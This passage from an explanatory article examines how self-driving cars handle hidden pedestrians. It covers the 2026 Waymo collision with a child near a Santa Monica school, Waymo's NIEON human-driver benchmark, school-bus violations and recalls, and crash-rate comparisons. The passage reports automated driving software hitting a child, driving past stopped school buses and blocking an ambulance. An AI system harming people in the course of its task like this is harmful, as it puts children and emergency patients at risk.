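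| | Ordinary street | School street at drop-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A child runs out of this queue once every | 10,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Chance of a collision per pass at 17 mph | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 83,000 |
| Chance of a collision per pass at 10 mph | 1 in 210 million | 1 in 210,000 |
| Total delay for each collision prevented | 12 years | 4 days |

Slowing prevents 60 percent of the collisions on both the school street and the ordinary street, and the remaining ones happen at a lower speed. But each prevented collision requires a thousand times as much delay on the ordinary street. A planner that can't distinguish the two will drive either too fast near schools or too slowly everywhere else.

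A map and a clock provide most of what the planner needs to distinguish a school street at drop-off time from an ordinary street. Camera detections can then refine its estimate of the probability that a child is out of sight. Children on the pavement, a crossing guard or an opening car door raise it, while an empty pavement at 8:30 suggests a school holiday and lowers it. As with leaning and looking at the kerb, the software should not simply multiply the likelihood ratios of these cues, because they share a cause, the school run.

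A pedestrian is easier to plan for if the sensors detect them before they walk behind a van than if they are hidden from the start. The tracker can keep the detected pedestrian on its list, extrapolate their path and increase the uncertainty until they reappear.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera.

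The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through the rear door on the far side, went round the front and hurried into the road from behind the next vehicle, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites one earlier case in federal records of a Waymo making contact with a child.

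When NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash, it described the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB later reported that the SUV was waiting in the queue. Either way, vehicles had stopped beside a school at the time of day when children get out of them.

The car could not use the girl's posture or gaze before she came into view, but other evidence was available. NHTSA lists the drop-off hour, other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The car's passenger had also just got out at the school.

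Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy on impact with a human driving.

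### How fast the model driver approaches

Waymo doesn't name the model, but it is probably NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), all at Waymo, describe it in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. NIEON represents a driver who is sober, never looks away and performs consistently. The researchers note that no such driver exists.

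The model first estimates when the driver would react, using a formula that Waymo fitted to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. The driver reacts sooner when evidence of danger builds up faster. The model then brakes about as hard as people do in emergencies, with deceleration rising to 8.3 metres per second squared in a little over a quarter of a second. It also tries swerving to each side.

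Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the automated car, including its approach speed. They designed it this way to separate *collision avoidance*, meaning emergency braking and steering, from *conflict avoidance*, which keeps emergencies from arising. Their examples of conflict avoidance include keeping a safe following distance and "managing occlusions".

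If Waymo used NIEON in this form, the attentive human driver in the model was already going 17 mph when the girl appeared. The comparison would then show that the car reacted faster than a person would have from the same speed and position, but not whether a careful person would have been driving that fast.

The reported speeds are enough to estimate how much a slower approach would have helped. The estimate is the author's own, not Waymo's or an investigator's. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped a car approaching at less than about 16 mph before it reached her.

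This assumes that the car would have been in the same place when the girl appeared, that she would have moved the same way, and that braking would have started at the same point. The last assumption is cautious, because a slower car covers less ground before its brakes take hold. The reported speeds are approximate, and rounding alone could put the threshold between about 15 and 17 mph. The girl ran from the car's left and it struck her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path and might have got clear if it had arrived a fraction of a second later.

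The margin was therefore very small. According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. By this estimate, a car that kept to 15 mph for another 12 metres would probably have stopped just in time.

By the same rule, a model human who would have hit the girl at 14 mph could have stopped in time only by approaching at less than about 10 mph (the square root of 17² − 14² is 9.6). The car's quicker reaction would thus have let it stop from an approach speed about 6 mph higher. If both braked equally hard, the car needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to produce the difference in contact speeds. Fast reactions can replace some caution, but here the car approached about 1 mph too fast to stop before hitting her.

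### Whether the car was cautious enough

NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians. The agency is also looking at how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the company did after the impact.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that it is ordinary for a child to appear from among double-parked cars at school dropoff. He would compare a robotaxi with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks before any child appears.

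The car was travelling at 17 mph, well below the limit, but that is weak evidence that the software had slowed for the school. The car had turned the corner shortly before and may still have been speeding up. Waymo's account does not mention any slowing before the girl appeared.

What a careful driver would have done is also uncertain. Some would have passed the queue at 10 mph, while others would have driven at 20 and been lucky. Researchers could record how fast people drive past such queues at drop-off time, then give the model human an approach speed from the careful end of that range. The resulting contact speed would be a much better answer to NHTSA's question than 14 mph.

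The results of Scanlon and colleagues suggest that their comparison of the Waymo with NIEON leaves out many relevant cases. They took reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo. In 39 cases, the Waymo had to respond to someone else's surprising action. The comparison covers only the 16 that led to an emergency. In those, the Waymo prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10, and the Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for NIEON.

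An earlier study of the same 39 cases found that the Waymo avoided 32 of the collisions, or 82 percent. So it avoided about 20 of them without emergency braking or swerving. Ordinary driving prevented more of these crashes than fast reactions did. Part of the reason may be that the simulated car obeyed the speed limit. Chandler's roads also differ from school streets with queues of parents' cars.

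Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark for new software. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the software's collision avoidance has to compare well with NIEON's in a set of scenarios. Because NIEON is given the car's speed, a car could pass this test even if it approached too fast. Waymo's other tests may catch that.

NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating separately. The NTSB's account of 3 March 2026 is preliminary, with all aspects of the crash still under investigation. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal on 9 November, mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

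### School buses

A stopped school bus can also hide children, but drivers don't have to estimate the risk. In Texas, for example, they must stop and stay stopped for a bus showing its stop signals, whether or not they can see a child. A self-driving car only has to recognise the signals and follow the rule.

Waymo's December 2025 recall, over cars that set off again too early, covered 3,067 vehicles. The recall report filed with NHTSA attributes the problem to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo had designed the software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes inferred that a car waiting for a bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get it out of the way.

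The error was therefore partly a wrong inference about the bus, not about any child. A mistaken guess about intention overrode a fixed rule. To correct this, Waymo stopped the software from giving priority to moving out of the way. The company linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The remedy reached all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The remedy may still have had some effect, because the fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the period since then is much longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

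One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

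The software correctly stopped and asked, and the assistant made the mistake. The question was only about lights and a stop arm, so this was again a failure to recognise or apply a rule, which better reading of pedestrians would not have prevented.

### Crash rates

Waymo's safety record is the best argument that fast reactions and caution can make up for missing inference. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash count with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

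| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must send to NHTSA, and include crashes that were not the car's fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties and cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human figures for how much it drives in each part of a city, and raises them to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to police.

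The adjustments are imperfect because the 32 percent is a national estimate that may not fit these cities, and the data don't allow a correction for time of day. But neither problem seems large enough to account for a 93 percent difference. Allowing for chance alone, a count as small as seven means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 97 percent.

Independent researchers have also found fewer crashes, though they do not give a figure for pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The institute's study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that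 of human drivers and its rate of injury crashes 81 percent below. The study still depends on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily.

These results suggest that a car doesn't need to read people as well as a human does to be safer overall. Human drivers can interpret a glance only if they are looking, and the human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or using a phone. A car that monitors the road constantly may avoid most collisions with pedestrians even if it interprets each pedestrian's behavior less well.

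However, the record doesn't show that inference is unnecessary. Waymo's embeddings may already carry some information about posture and activity, and crash rates don't show how much that information helps compared with fast braking or lower speeds. An average is also a poor guide to safety in uncommon places. If school streets at drop-off accounted for one of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes, the overall reduction would be 93 percent whether none or two of Waymo's seven crashes happened there. The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven.

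### The costs of caution

If Waymo's cars often braked for no good reason, other drivers would probably rear-end them more. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

Needless braking has therefore not made Waymo's cars more likely than others to be hit from behind. But the second reduction is much smaller than the first. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because it is the driver behind who has to react. Unexpected braking could account for the rest, but the rates alone can't show how much it contributes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, according to its own figures.

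*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports three events, some real and some simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist struck a Waymo at low speed. Each time, the car had just slowed and stopped in a way the other person may not have expected. For instance, someone who plans to walk behind a passing car may walk into it if it stops. These events are old and few, but they show that stopping isn't always safe when a car has misjudged what someone is about to do.

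Hesitation can also do harm without a collision. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), an unofficial copy of an article from The Verge, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in early March. Excessive caution may not have been the reason. Such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must report, according to the article.

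Crash rates also leave out close calls. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars around its buses. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The car did not touch the student, so the incident is not included in crash-rate comparisons with human drivers.
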